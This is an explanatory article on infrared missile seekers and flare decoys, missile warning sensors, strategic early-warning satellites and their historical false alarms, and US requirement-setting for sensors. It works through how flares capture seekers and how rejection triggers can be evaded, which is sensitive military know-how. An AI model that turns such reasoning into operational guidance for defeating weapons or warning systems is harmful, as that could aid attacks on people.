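An infrared seeker, the sensor in the nose of a heat-seeking missile, detects the radiation that every warm object gives off. Unlike a radar, it does not transmit a signal that could warn the target, so a pilot's first warning may be the flash of the launch. The American Sidewinder became the model for these missiles. Nationalist Chinese pilots from Taiwan first used it in combat in September 1958, shooting down at least four MiG-17 fighters, according to *Freedoms Flying Snake*, an article from Marine Corps University. The Soviet Union then built a near copy, which Western forces called the Atoll.

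In early seekers, a small telescope focuses the scene onto a spinning disc, called the reticle, with a heat detector behind it. If half the disc is clear and half is opaque, radiation from an off-centre target reaches the detector in one pulse per turn, and the timing of the pulses shows which side the target is on. The seeker turns its telescope towards the target until the image sits at the centre of the disc, where the pulses disappear. A separate control loop moves the missile's fins to keep the bearing to the target constant, which puts the missile on a collision course to a point ahead of the aircraft.

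Sunlit clouds can be brighter than an aircraft, so designers divided the clear half of the disc into narrow spokes. As the disc spins, the spokes alternately pass and block all of a small image, but a cloud's image spreads over several spokes and hardly flickers. In White's example, the spokes would make ten cycles around a full disc, so a disc that spins 100 times a second makes a small target flicker at 1,000 hertz. An electronic filter keeps that frequency and suppresses the rest. The seeker could therefore already reject false targets by their size, but this does not work against flares, because a distant flare is also small.

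This design, called spin-scan, keeps the target in view throughout each turn. An aircraft could exploit that with a jammer, an infrared lamp whose flashes shift the target's apparent direction. Partly for this reason, designers moved to conical scan, in which the seeker's view sweeps in a circle. A target far off centre drops out of view for part of each sweep, along with its lamp. Later seekers swept an even smaller field of view across the scene. The newest use a grid of detectors, like the sensor in a digital camera, to record the whole scene at once. The AIM-9X, the latest Sidewinder described in the U.S. Air Force's *AIM-9 Sidewinder*, has an imaging seeker.

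Seekers also began to use longer wavelengths. Early detectors worked best at about 2 to 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), where most of an aircraft's infrared signal comes from hot engine parts. On most jets, those parts are visible only from around the tail. Better detectors later extended coverage to about 5 micrometres, which let a missile detect the exhaust plume and attack from any direction.

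### Why a flare captured the early seekers

With two sources in view, a simple seeker points at their average position, weighted by brightness. If a flare is *k* times as bright as the aircraft and the angle between them is *s*, the seeker points at an angle from the aircraft of

*ks* / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the flare is four times as bright as the aircraft and the seeker's view extends 1 degree in every direction from its centre. When the flare and the aircraft are 1.25 degrees apart, the aircraft is at the edge of the view and the flare is only 0.25 degrees from the centre. As they move further apart, the seeker loses the aircraft. Most infrared missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so the missile will almost certainly miss. If the aircraft were four times as bright as the flare, the flare would leave the view first.

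(The formula treats every part of the view as equally sensitive. In a real spin-scan seeker, sensitivity peaks partway out and then falls, so the aircraft's pull weakens before it reaches the edge.)

A flare must be bright to work, but White explains that it must also reach full brightness while it is still close to the aircraft, because otherwise it may leave the seeker's view before it has any effect. It must burn until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view, or the seeker will return to the aircraft. It must also separate slowly enough for the seeker to follow it.

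It also has to be small, and a small object can outshine a jet engine only by being much hotter. Planck's law gives the radiation from each unit of a hot surface at wavelength *λ* and absolute temperature *T* as proportional to

1 / [*λ*⁵(e^(*c*/*λT*) − 1)]

where *c* is about 14,400 if *λ* is in micrometres and *T* in kelvins. Take an engine part at 800 kelvins and a flare at 2,300, which are round numbers for illustration. At 2 micrometres the flare emits about 370 times as much as an equal area of engine, but at 4 micrometres only about 23 times as much. The move to longer wavelengths therefore reduced the flare's advantage, though it did not remove it.

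### Detecting that a flare has appeared

Flare rejection has two stages. A trigger detects a change in the scene like one a flare would cause, and a response then protects the seeker's track on the aircraft. Like any detector, the trigger can miss a flare or raise a false alarm.

The simplest trigger is a sudden rise in intensity. An aircraft in steady flight brightens only gradually as the missile approaches, whereas a flare has to light up quickly to work, before it leaves the seeker's view. A sudden rise is still weak evidence of a flare, because an aircraft also brightens abruptly when its pilot lights the afterburner, and White notes that timing alone cannot separate a decoy from an aircraft. Missiles therefore use the trigger to start other checks.

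A decoy that brightens slowly may never set off the trigger, but it may also leave the seeker's field of view before it is bright enough to divert the missile. Suppose it separates from the aircraft at 50 metres a second. A field of view extending 1 degree from its centre covers 17 metres at a range of 1 km, which the decoy crosses in about a third of a second. At 5 km it covers 87 metres, which takes 1.7 seconds. White therefore considers slow-rising decoys more useful at long range but unreliable on their own.

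A stronger test compares the target's brightness in two infrared bands, or colours. A flare is hotter than an aircraft, so it emits a larger share of its radiation at short wavelengths. In the Planck example, the flare is 5.5 times as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4, while the engine part is about a third as bright at 2 as at 4. A two-colour seeker measures both bands, using either two detectors or one detector behind a reticle with two filters, and divides one reading by the other. As in monopulse radar, the division cancels the overall strength of the signal, so making the flare larger does not change the ratio. The extra brightness that captured early seekers therefore does not help against a two-colour seeker.

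A decoy must be cooler to pass the colour test, so decoy makers have used materials that react with oxygen in the air instead of burning a self-contained mixture. White says these match an aircraft's spectrum better, but they are usually less intense, and their output varies with altitude and airspeed. They suit aircraft that give off little heat. The ratio cannot distinguish a decoy of the right colour from the aircraft, and if the decoy is also bright enough, the weighted average applies again.

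A third group of triggers relies on motion. A flare has no engine, so the air slows it quickly and it falls. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, a short technical summary, lists this deceleration among the cues a seeker with a narrow field of view can use. An aircraft crossing the line of sight 2 km away at 250 metres a second moves through about 7 degrees a second, while a flare that has slowed to 100 metres a second at the same distance moves through only about 3. If the seeker's turning rate drops that sharply, it is probably following a flare.

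When the missile is directly behind the aircraft, however, a slowing flare moves straight towards the missile and hardly shifts across its view. A decoy that kept pace with the aircraft for a few seconds would also remove the difference in motion, though it would need some way to overcome drag.

The same summary mentions the flare's position above or below the target as another possible cue. Most aircraft eject flares downwards, so a seeker could favour the upper of two sources. But physics doesn't require a flare to start below the aircraft. White describes dispensers on helicopters and transports that fire sideways, and a flare from one of those might not be the lower source when the seeker has to choose.

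An imaging array can apply several of these tests to each object in the scene, and can also test its shape. Shape becomes useful only as the missile gets close. If 128 detectors span a view 4 degrees wide, each covers about 5 metres at a range of 10 km, so an aircraft 15 metres long spans only about three detectors. At 1 km, the same aircraft spans about 27. Shape is therefore much less useful for rejecting a decoy released early in the missile's flight than one released near the end.

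### Protecting the track

Once the trigger fires, the seeker can briefly ignore new measurements and keep turning at the rate it measured just before the flare appeared. By the time it resumes normal tracking, the flare should have burned out or left the view. This works well if the aircraft flies steadily. If the pilot turns at five times the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft will be about 25 metres from the predicted position after one second and about 98 metres after two, by *d* = ½*at*². At a range of 2 km, a view extending 1 degree from its centre covers only 35 metres to each side, so the seeker would find the aircraft again after one second but not after two.

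If the hold is too short, the flare may still be burning near the aircraft when normal tracking resumes, so the designer has to match the hold time to how long the enemy's flares burn and how fast they fall away. False alarms are also a problem, because they make the missile ignore a real aircraft that may be turning.

Another response is to narrow the field of view around the aircraft's expected position so that the flare leaves it sooner, but the aircraft can then leave it with a smaller turn. A seeker that can separate the sources may instead keep tracking the old one and reject the new one. This loses less information but depends on labeling each source correctly. If the flare and the aircraft overlap when the trigger fires, the seeker can reject the aircraft.

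Pilots can also release several different decoys together or one after another, and the seeker's response to the first may leave it vulnerable to the second. When White wrote in 2012, no fielded system could identify the type of an approaching infrared missile, so using a mixture also meant the crew didn't have to guess which decoy would work. A combination that fails at 10,000 feet may succeed at 2,000 because the geometry changes as the missile closes in.

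White advises testers to score the trigger and the response separately, because either can fail. If a seeker follows a decoy, testers must find out whether its rejection circuit triggered and, if it did, whether the track moved to a later decoy in the sequence. If the seeker stays on the aircraft, they must find out whether the circuit triggered or the flare was too dim to capture any missile. Counting successes alone would credit the rejection circuit even when the flare was too dim.

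### The AIM-9P and the Soviet flares

The best-known story of flare rejection failing comes from John Manclark, who commanded a secret US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters in Nevada. He recalled that in 1987 the squadron tested the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder with a seeker designed to reject flares. The missile rejected American flares and went for the target, but it followed Soviet flares. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Eric Palmer Blog, 2012) quotes Manclark as saying that the Soviet flares were "dirty, and none of them looked the same". They differed from the American ones in burn time, intensity and separation. A longer quotation of his account adds that the CIA had supplied the flare dispenser, which came from a Soviet attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan.

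Manclark did not say which difference caused the failure, but any of the three could have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American flares reach full brightness in a tenth of a second and the designers set the trigger to fire on any rise that takes less than two-tenths. A Soviet flare that took three-tenths would not set it off. A flare that fell away more slowly might not set off a motion trigger, and one that burned longer than expected could still be in view when the seeker stopped holding its course. Soviet flares also varied from one to another, so no single adjustment to the trigger or the hold time would suit them all.

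Defense Industry Daily credits the quotation to an article by Bill Sweetman in *Aviation Week*. Elmtree Forge's *Flying Soviet fighters back when* (2012), another blog post, quotes the same passage and names Manclark as the speaker. He probably told the story in a talk near Washington, which the Air Force Association announced in *AFA's Next Mitchell Hour* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* dates the talk to 31 July, and the Eric Palmer post appeared three days later. All the copies therefore rely on Manclark's memory of events 25 years earlier. No public test report or second witness seems to confirm the AIM-9P result, and Manclark did not say how many trials there were or which version of the missile the squadron used.

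Manclark was well placed to know, though. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *John T. Manclark*, shows that he led the squadron from November 1985 to November 1987, retired as a colonel (not a general, as some retellings have it) and later directed testing and evaluation for the whole Air Force. He also said the same thing had happened with other systems, which he couldn't discuss because they were still in service. The story is physically plausible and comes from a credible witness, but it is not enough to show how often the AIM-9P failed, or why.

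### American flares against Soviet seekers

The US Air Force had run the opposite kind of test years earlier, with American flares and a real Soviet seeker. Between December 1970 and February 1971, crews flew a fighter one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber. A pod under the fighter carried the guidance sections of a Soviet Atoll missile and an American Falcon. Once both seekers were tracking the bomber, it released one, two or three standard flares, turned by 40 degrees and climbed 500 feet, while the fighter flew straight on. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a formerly secret report, records that the flares drew off the Atoll in every valid test and the Falcon in all but one. In that test, the bomber released a single flare with the fighter five miles behind, and the flare seemed to burn less well than the others.

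The report warns readers to consider the test conditions before relying on these results. The bombers' exhaust was fairly cool, and a single flare was about ten times as bright as a B-52 in the Atoll's waveband and about four times as bright in the Falcon's. Those ratios are rough, since the report estimates that one model of the bomber emitted about three times as much radiation in the Atoll's band as the other. The hotter model flew with its exhaust at about 420°C, but an earlier measurement at 500°C had found well over twice as much radiation in that band. Against a bomber that hot, the flare would have been only about four times as bright in the Atoll's band. The seekers also stayed at a nearly fixed distance from the target instead of flying towards it as a missile would.

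These flights cannot corroborate Manclark, because they tested whether American flares worked, while his test was of whether an American seeker could resist Soviet flares. But another set of trials in the same volume supports his more general complaint that whenever the Air Force built a simulator of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, the real system turned out to be different. In 1969 the Air Force tried an infrared countermeasure called the QRC-399 on both the Sidewinder and the Atoll, which White calls almost a carbon copy of the Sidewinder. The Atoll went off course sooner because its seeker could turn faster, so engineers who had used a Sidewinder as a stand-in for the Atoll would have got the timing wrong.

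A result from a real missile can also mislead if it depends on a peculiarity of that missile. In the early 1970s, testers fired 17 American Redeye missiles at a drone carrying an infrared jammer, and all 17 missed. The eighteenth, fired with the jammer off, hit. White explains that the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in the electronics that only the Redeye had. The Redeye also used a shorter wavelength, at which a jammer could more easily outshine the aircraft. Later conical-scan missiles missed less often and by less, so the Redeye test overstated how well jammers worked against conical-scan seekers in general.

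Repeating a test does not remove this problem. If a seeker rejects American flares in all of 100 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails against fewer than about 3 per cent of such flares under those conditions. That figure does not apply to Soviet flares, however many American ones are tested. Whether an engineer or a learning procedure fits a discrimination rule to the available decoys, the rule has been validated only against those decoys.

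A test for telling flares from engines can be trusted beyond the decoys it was tried on if the difference it uses has a physical cause. Soviet and American flares may burn for different lengths of time, but any small flare must be hot to outshine a jet engine, so a colour test that rejects hot flares should also work fairly well on foreign ones. Even so, White believes that a decoy designer who knows how a missile works can always find a way to defeat it, given enough time and money.

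## What missile-warning sensors must withstand

A flare protects an aircraft only if the aircraft releases it in time. Many military aircraft therefore carry a missile approach warner, which detects the missile itself and triggers flares or a jammer. Strategic missile warning systems also detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, but they do so from satellites up to 36,000 km away and then check the result with radar.

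The two jobs differ most in what a mistake costs. Suppose an alarm has a probability *p* of being real. Acting on it makes sense if

pM > (1 − p)F

where *M* is the loss from ignoring a real missile and *F* is the loss from reacting to a false one. Rearranging gives *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm wastes $1,000 worth of flares and a missed missile destroys a $50 million aircraft, the crew should react to any alarm with a better than 1-in-50,000 chance of being real. A warner can be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be worth obeying, as long as the flares last.

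Retaliating against a false alarm and failing to retaliate against a real nuclear attack would both be catastrophic. If the two losses are roughly equal, the probability *p* that the attack is real has to exceed one half to justify retaliation, and a single alarm leaves it far below that. US radars have watched for long-range missiles since 1960 and no attack has come, so even one false alarm a decade would make any given alarm much more likely to be false than real. Operators of strategic warning systems at least have minutes to gather more evidence.

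### Warning an aircraft

A rocket motor is an open flame, and White explains that it radiates from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all the sun's radiation in one part of the ultraviolet, so a sensor below the ozone has a dark background in which almost anything bright is man-made. But air scatters ultraviolet strongly, which limits the sensor's range, and ozone over cities shortens it further. At high altitude, more sunlight gets through. An afterburner would also dazzle the aircraft's own sensor.

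Infrared travels further. It may also let the sensor track a missile after its motor burns out, because air friction heats the missile's body. This matters most against air-to-air missiles, whose motors can stop miles from the target. But infrared sensors also pick up many other heat sources, natural and man-made. Comparing several infrared bands helps pick out a missile's exhaust, because the hot carbon dioxide in it radiates strongly at particular wavelengths.

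Designers add tests of size and motion. A rocket motor looks like a point, while most natural sources look larger. A missile's steering also keeps it at a nearly constant bearing from the aircraft, but a fire 1 km to the side of an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second drifts backwards by about 6 degrees a second. A fire straight ahead would pass the bearing test, so the warning sensor also has to check how fast the source is brightening.

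The brightness *E* of a steady source is proportional to 1/*R*², where *R* is its distance. If the source approaches at speed *v*, its brightness grows at a rate of 2*vE*/*R*, and so

R/v = 2E / (dE/dt)

The left-hand side is the time to impact, which the warner can estimate from brightness alone, without knowing the missile's distance, speed or power. A missile 2 km away and closing at 500 metres a second brightens by 50 per cent a second, which gives 4 seconds. A fire 5 km ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second brightens by only 4 per cent a second, which gives 50 seconds. The estimate is rough, because a real motor's output varies and the air absorbs some of its radiation. A sudden explosion can also brighten faster than any missile. White concludes that no single feature is enough and that a good warner has to combine several.

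A missile warner has little time to check a detection. White notes that crews in Iraq saw shoulder-launched missiles coming from as close as 1 to 2 km, or even less. At an average of 500 metres a second, a missile covers 1.5 km in three seconds, so half a second of extra checking uses a sixth of that time. The warner must also cover every direction and keep working while its own aircraft's flares, exhaust and rotor blades interfere with its view. If it is directing a laser jammer, it must also report the missile's direction accurately, because the jammer's beam is very narrow.

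White treats missile warning as a problem of telling a missile from its background. His list of difficulties includes cities and the aircraft's own flares, but not an enemy who tries to trigger a false warning. Such an enemy would have to reproduce a missile's flame, steady bearing and rising brightness together, which takes something close to a rocket flying at the aircraft. That makes imitation fairly expensive, though less so than if the rocket also had to hit the aircraft.

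### Watching for an attack on a country

For some forty years the main American warning satellites were those of the Defense Support Program, most of which stayed above roughly the same point on the equator. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)* describes an infrared telescope mounted at a slight angle on a spinning satellite, so that it swept the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds. Its 2,048 detectors were most sensitive at 2.7 micrometres. Moist air absorbs strongly around that wavelength, so it dims a fire on the ground far more than a rocket above the clouds. It also dims ground fires more than sunlight reflected off high cloud tops.

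Miller (1974), in *U.S. Moves to Upgrade Missile Warning*, lists forest fires, blast furnaces and sunlit cloud edges among the sources that could cause false launch detections. Controllers could raise the threshold of each detector separately, and an onboard processor discarded events of low interest. The main test was motion, and the system confirmed a launch only after detections on several successive sweeps. Each detector covered a patch of ground less than two nautical miles (3.7 km) across. A missile moving over the ground at 1 km a second would move 10 km, or nearly three patches, between sweeps, while a brush fire would stay in the same patch. The satellites typically detected a Soviet launch within 90 seconds of lift-off, and each further sweep for confirmation would have added ten seconds.

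The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 3)* explains that operators could also mark out an area of interest and make the sensor more sensitive there, to catch faint targets such as anti-ship missiles. This applied the usual trade-off between missed targets and false alarms to that area alone.

Once a missile's motor stops, an infrared satellite of this kind loses it and radar has to take over. The radar measures a series of positions, and a computer fits a path to them to predict where the missile will land. Any large object in the part of the sky the radar watches can cause a false alarm. The Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978), a formerly secret memo, attributes one in October 1960 to the Moon and another in 1966 to a group of satellites. An echo from the Moon takes about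 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and the late echo can look like a prompt one from something much nearer.

A warning system can also detect a real launch but wrongly predict where the missile will land. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the national security adviser that sensors had picked up Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual. But the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so duty officers convened an emergency conference.

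The Department of Defense memo describes three alarm levels. By its calculations, false alarms should occur less than once a year at the lowest level and less than once in 25 years at the highest. The highest level had two false alarms in less than two years, in March 1975 and December 1976, though two events are too few to prove the calculation wrong. Those two alarms came from a staff mistake and a computer hardware fault, while the Moon, the satellites and an American Polaris missile launch had raised only the lowest level. Tests on brightness and motion can remove a misleading object in the sky, but not an error that enters the system after those tests. On each of these occasions, NORAD's commander recorded no confidence that an attack was under way.

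### Dual phenomenology and the false warnings

Dual phenomenology means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. One sensor can expose the other's false alarm, because sunlight on a cloud produces no radar echo on a ballistic path and the Moon has no rocket exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. The Space Review gives dual phenomenology as one reason for building the infrared satellites, which could provide up to 27 minutes' warning of a land-based missile, compared with about 15 from the radars. Waiting for radar confirmation therefore takes about 12 of the 27 minutes. Some attacks would leave far less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon that left Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

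In the best-known American false warning, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a massive Soviet attack. Both *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blame a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the cause was apparently routine testing of an overworked computer system. According to *False Alarm*, a memo to the President, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do. Staff then looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches, and the radar sites reported no attack either.

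Neither the infrared nor the radar sensors malfunctioned in 1979. The false data entered where their signals were combined, and because the tape simulated every signal of an attack, the two could appear to agree. Comparing the two kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) helped only because people bypassed the computer and checked the sensors directly. The comparison has to use data from before the two streams are combined, or a single error can make both sensors appear to confirm an attack.

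On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another warning. According to The Black Vault's *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*, the screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, and the erratic count made operators suspicious. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that almost identical data appeared three days later. That time officials did not convene a threat conference, although some bomber crews started their engines. A competent deceiver would send plausible numbers instead of an erratic count.

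Soviet warning satellites produced the false alarm closest to the case that dual phenomenology was meant for. On 26 September 1983, they reported one missile from the United States and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the reports because of an unlucky alignment with the satellites' orbit. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for other evidence instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. The lack of confirmation from a second source exposed the false alarm, but only because Petrov was willing to wait for it.

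In the usual account of January 1995, Russian radar crews briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine-launched missile, until its path showed that it was not heading for Russia. As with the launches near the Kurils, the object was real but the observers misjudged where it was going. Enemy deception caused none of the four warnings. They still did some harm, because repeated false alarms can lead people to disbelieve a real one. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after 1979 the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

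Dual phenomenology is a strong defence against a deliberate false alarm. To pass both checks, an enemy needs something that burns like a missile and follows a missile's path, most obviously a rocket. Most states would hesitate to fire one towards a nuclear power as a trick, but a country with its own missiles could do it. Both sensors would then correctly detect a rocket, but neither could show whether it carried a warhead.

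Requiring infrared and radar to agree before issuing a warning makes a real attack easier to hide, because the enemy has to defeat only one of them. Suppose each sensor independently misses one attack in a hundred. Requiring both to detect an attack raises the misses to about two in a hundred. Accepting either sensor alone cuts them to one in ten thousand, but then a false alarm from either is enough to trigger a warning. In practice commanders use judgement instead of a fixed rule, but if one sensor fails they must still either trust the other alone or go without a warning.

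Replacing a lost sensor takes far longer than any attack. In 1978 the Department of Defense estimated that it would take at least 45 days to replace a warning satellite, or up to 61 if another rocket occupied the launch pad. A failing sensor can be harder to deal with than one that has stopped working. By April 1984, two ageing satellites that the Air Force kept as backups had misidentified several launches, according to the third part of The Space Review's history.

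### The illumination of 1975

On 18 October 1975, something in the western Soviet Union lit up the infrared sensors of the US warning satellite over the Indian Ocean. Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), which quotes press reports from the time, gives the intensity as 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a forest fire. Five more incidents followed, at least one lasting over four hours. In November, two other US satellites in different orbits had similar trouble with their horizon sensors. The danger was that the glare could hide a real launch, much as noise jamming hides an echo. Nobody could have mistaken the glare itself for a launch, because no missile motor burns for four hours.

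Many in the Pentagon first suspected that the Soviet Union was testing lasers, and Aviation Week (1975) ran the story as "Anti-Satellite Laser Use Suspected". The new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, soon played this down, and background material from his department pointed to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines. A large gas fire could easily outshine the rockets that such sensors were built to detect. Gas fires are the most likely explanation but not a proven one, since The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* says only that the Pentagon came to think them possible.

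The Air Force still went on to modify sensors against laser blinding. That work had started before the first incident; Miller had described a planned laser detector and protective shutter ten months earlier. In 1978 the Department of Defense still doubted that Soviet lasers could damage the satellites or blind them permanently. To jam them temporarily, the Soviets would have had to find them first, and Soviet telescopes could do that only on clear nights.

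Even if a laser had been confirmed, the intent behind it might have remained unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* describes American lasers in Hawaii illuminating Soviet spy satellites. Critics said the lasers were meant to disrupt the satellites, while officials said they were harmlessly measuring distance.

### The satellites that replaced them

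The last two Defense Support Program satellites took part in a military exercise in early September 2026, and controllers then moved them to a graveyard orbit. The US Space Force announced their retirement on 1 October (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, had already taken over most of the work. Some of its sensors can stare at a chosen area continuously, without the ten-second gap between sweeps. The sixth and last of its main satellites entered service in March 2023 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space-Based Infrared System*).

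The next system, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is late. Payload problems delayed the first launch from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, and Albon's article of 1 October still describes the Space Force as preparing to field its new generation. Raytheon has delivered sensors for two satellites over the equator, according to SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor*. The Space Force wants to cancel the polar satellites, but ExecutiveBiz reports that the House Armed Services Committee has voted to authorise $415 million to continue them.

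In the longer term, the Space Force plans to rely on large numbers of small satellites in lower orbits. An enemy gains much less by blinding one satellite among hundreds than one among a handful. But Albon (2024), in *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*, quotes an officer admitting that the service had so far put less effort into making the new satellites survive a nuclear attack than into tracking faster missiles. Adding satellites also does not add a second physical means of detection. If a hundred satellites carry the same infrared sensor and software, a source that deceives one may deceive any other with a similar view.

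### What war has and has not tested

Tactical sensors face real countermeasures in war, and their users can then correct the sensors' weaknesses. After Hamburg, British bombers kept dropping foil, so German engineers could study new examples and test each fix against a later raid. Missile approach warners can improve in the same way because missiles and flares are in regular use. The short-range shots in Iraq, for instance, showed designers how fast a warner must react. However, public accounts of wartime fixes to warners are hard to find, so the evidence for this kind of learning comes mainly from radar.

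Wartime feedback also has gaps. A surviving crew can report a false alarm, but a missed missile may leave only wreckage and no clear reason why the warner failed. Even so, a failure in combat may prompt an investigation within days.

By mid-1973 the Defense Support Program had detected 1,014 missile launches. Its satellites detected Iraqi missiles in 1991 and, with their successors, gave warning of Iran's strikes on Israel in April and October 2024. This record is good evidence of how the sensors perform on ordinary launches. But public accounts of these launches mention no attempt to deceive the satellites, so the record offers little evidence of how the sensors would perform against deception. Engineers also learned from the false warnings, but those were caused by tapes, chips and sunlight, and the illumination of 1975 was probably caused by gas fires.

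The lack of known deception is also weak evidence that nobody has prepared any. Britain and Germany had both kept foil in reserve before Hamburg. A country with a trick against strategic warning would have even more reason to hold it back, since it would want the trick to work on the first day of a nuclear war and might never need it again. Designers of these systems therefore have to learn about countermeasures from intelligence, analysis and tests, with almost no combat record to show where they have guessed wrong.

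## How the enemy enters the requirements, and how sensors are kept current

Seeker designers can plan only for the flares they know about or can imagine, so they rely heavily on what intelligence officers tell them. In the United States, designers get this information through a threat assessment, which describes the enemy's equipment, and a requirement, which sets how well the sensor must work against it.

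### From threat assessment to specification

The standard American threat assessment is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. AcqNotes' *Intelligence & Security*, a page on a procurement reference site, explains that each programme needs a report specific to its system. Managers use the report to compare the planned system with what an enemy will probably have when that system enters service.

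The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), an instruction on using intelligence when buying equipment, set a longer horizon by requiring programme managers to plan for the threat expected at least ten years after initial operational capability, the date when the first units can use the system.

The people who set the requirement and those who will develop the system then choose the critical intelligence parameters together. These are the facts about the enemy on which the design depends most. The 2020 instruction refers readers to a directive on a secret network for a definition. But the Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) defines a critical intelligence parameter as a threat capability or threshold, "changes to which could critically impact the effectiveness and survivability of the proposed system".

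The radar in the earlier burn-through example could detect an aircraft at 11 km when the power of the aircraft's jammer multiplied by its antenna gain was 1 kilowatt. Burn-through range is inversely proportional to the square root of this product. If the radar needs a range of at least 8 km to be useful, it meets the requirement until the product reaches about 2 kilowatts, so that value is a natural critical intelligence parameter.

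Suppose the enemy has the 1-kilowatt jammer when the radar enters service and raises its power by 10 per cent a year. The jammer passes 2 kilowatts in the eighth year and reaches 2.6 in the tenth, when the radar detects the aircraft at only about 7 km. A designer who considered only the threat at entry into service would approve this radar, but would reject it or at least plan an upgrade after looking ten years ahead.

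The requirement then has to go into the contract. Under the 2020 instruction, buyers who invite bids must translate requirements into "technical engineering level specifications that exceed threat parameters". For the example radar, the specification would require detection at 8 km against a jammer of more than 2.6 kilowatts, and at a longer range in clear conditions. The US military usually keeps the real values secret, because an enemy who knew them would know how strong a jammer to build.

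A missile approach warner needs the same treatment, because one that passes in clear conditions could fail badly under countermeasures. Its specification might require it to detect 95 per cent of missiles fired from 3 km away in clear conditions. A specification under countermeasures would require the same detection rate at that range while the aircraft releases its own flares and a specified decoy burns nearby, and would limit false alarms per hour.

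Once a programme has its parameters, Air Force intelligence centres watch for changes in them. They are supposed to warn the programme before the enemy crosses a threshold, in time to fund an upgrade. If the enemy crosses it, the programme manager must convene a board to decide what to do. But the Department of the Air Force makes continuous monitoring depend on available resources, so a threshold could go unwatched for a while.

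A bigger weakness is that officials can set a threshold only for something they have thought to measure. Before Hamburg, a list of German radar thresholds might have included the power of British transmitters but not strips of foil. A figure for the burn time of Soviet flares would not have helped the AIM-9P's designers with a difference in how fast the flares separated. The U.S. Space Force tries to reduce such surprises by asking the people who write requirements to identify new technologies that would seriously degrade the system if an enemy fielded them.

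Parameters are harder to choose for learned detectors. For Würzlaus, wind speed was an obvious candidate, but if a learned rule combines thousands of image features, its builders may not know which change in a flare would matter. They could vary one property at a time in simulation and see where detection fails, but a real decoy may change several at once.

### Who sets the requirement since the 2025 reform

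For 22 years the American services put their major requirements through a common process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close it within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The individual services went back to setting their own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which brings together their second-ranking officers, must now rank the main operational problems each year.

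*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo from the Office of the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), aims to field new technology faster. A requirement that a sensor work under jamming or among decoys now belongs mainly in each service's own requirements documents, and from there goes into the contract.

The 2020 instruction is part of the rules for buying equipment, so closing JCIDS did not by itself cancel it. But the instruction relied on JCIDS rules for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's review of crossed thresholds, and the Air Force's monitoring procedures follow the JCIDS manual. Unless new rules replace these links, an intelligence centre could detect a change in the threat with no clear body above the service to judge what it means for everyone else. The Space Force has a separate internal certification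 that each capability has approved parameters.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) quotes a service official who welcomed the speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The procurement specialist Bill Greenwalt was unsure how a new body for integrating technology would take account of the commanders who fight with the equipment. A rushed process could neglect resistance to countermeasures, because a sensor without it can still perform perfectly in a demonstration where nobody jams it. But a slow process may deliver a sensor that resists only ten-year-old countermeasures.

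Britain has long divided military requirements between two documents. In a User Requirement Document, the armed forces set out what they need to do, such as fly transports into an airfield within range of shoulder-launched missiles. In a System Requirement Document, engineers turn that need into measurable performance, such as a detection rate among flares. Separating the two makes it easier to see whether a sensor that meets its specification would protect the transports.

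### Updating the sensor

Even a good specification goes out of date, so the military also changes sensors after delivery, which engineers call reprogramming. The data they load, known as intelligence mission data, includes the signatures of enemy equipment. Each programme needs a plan for supplying this data throughout the system's life.

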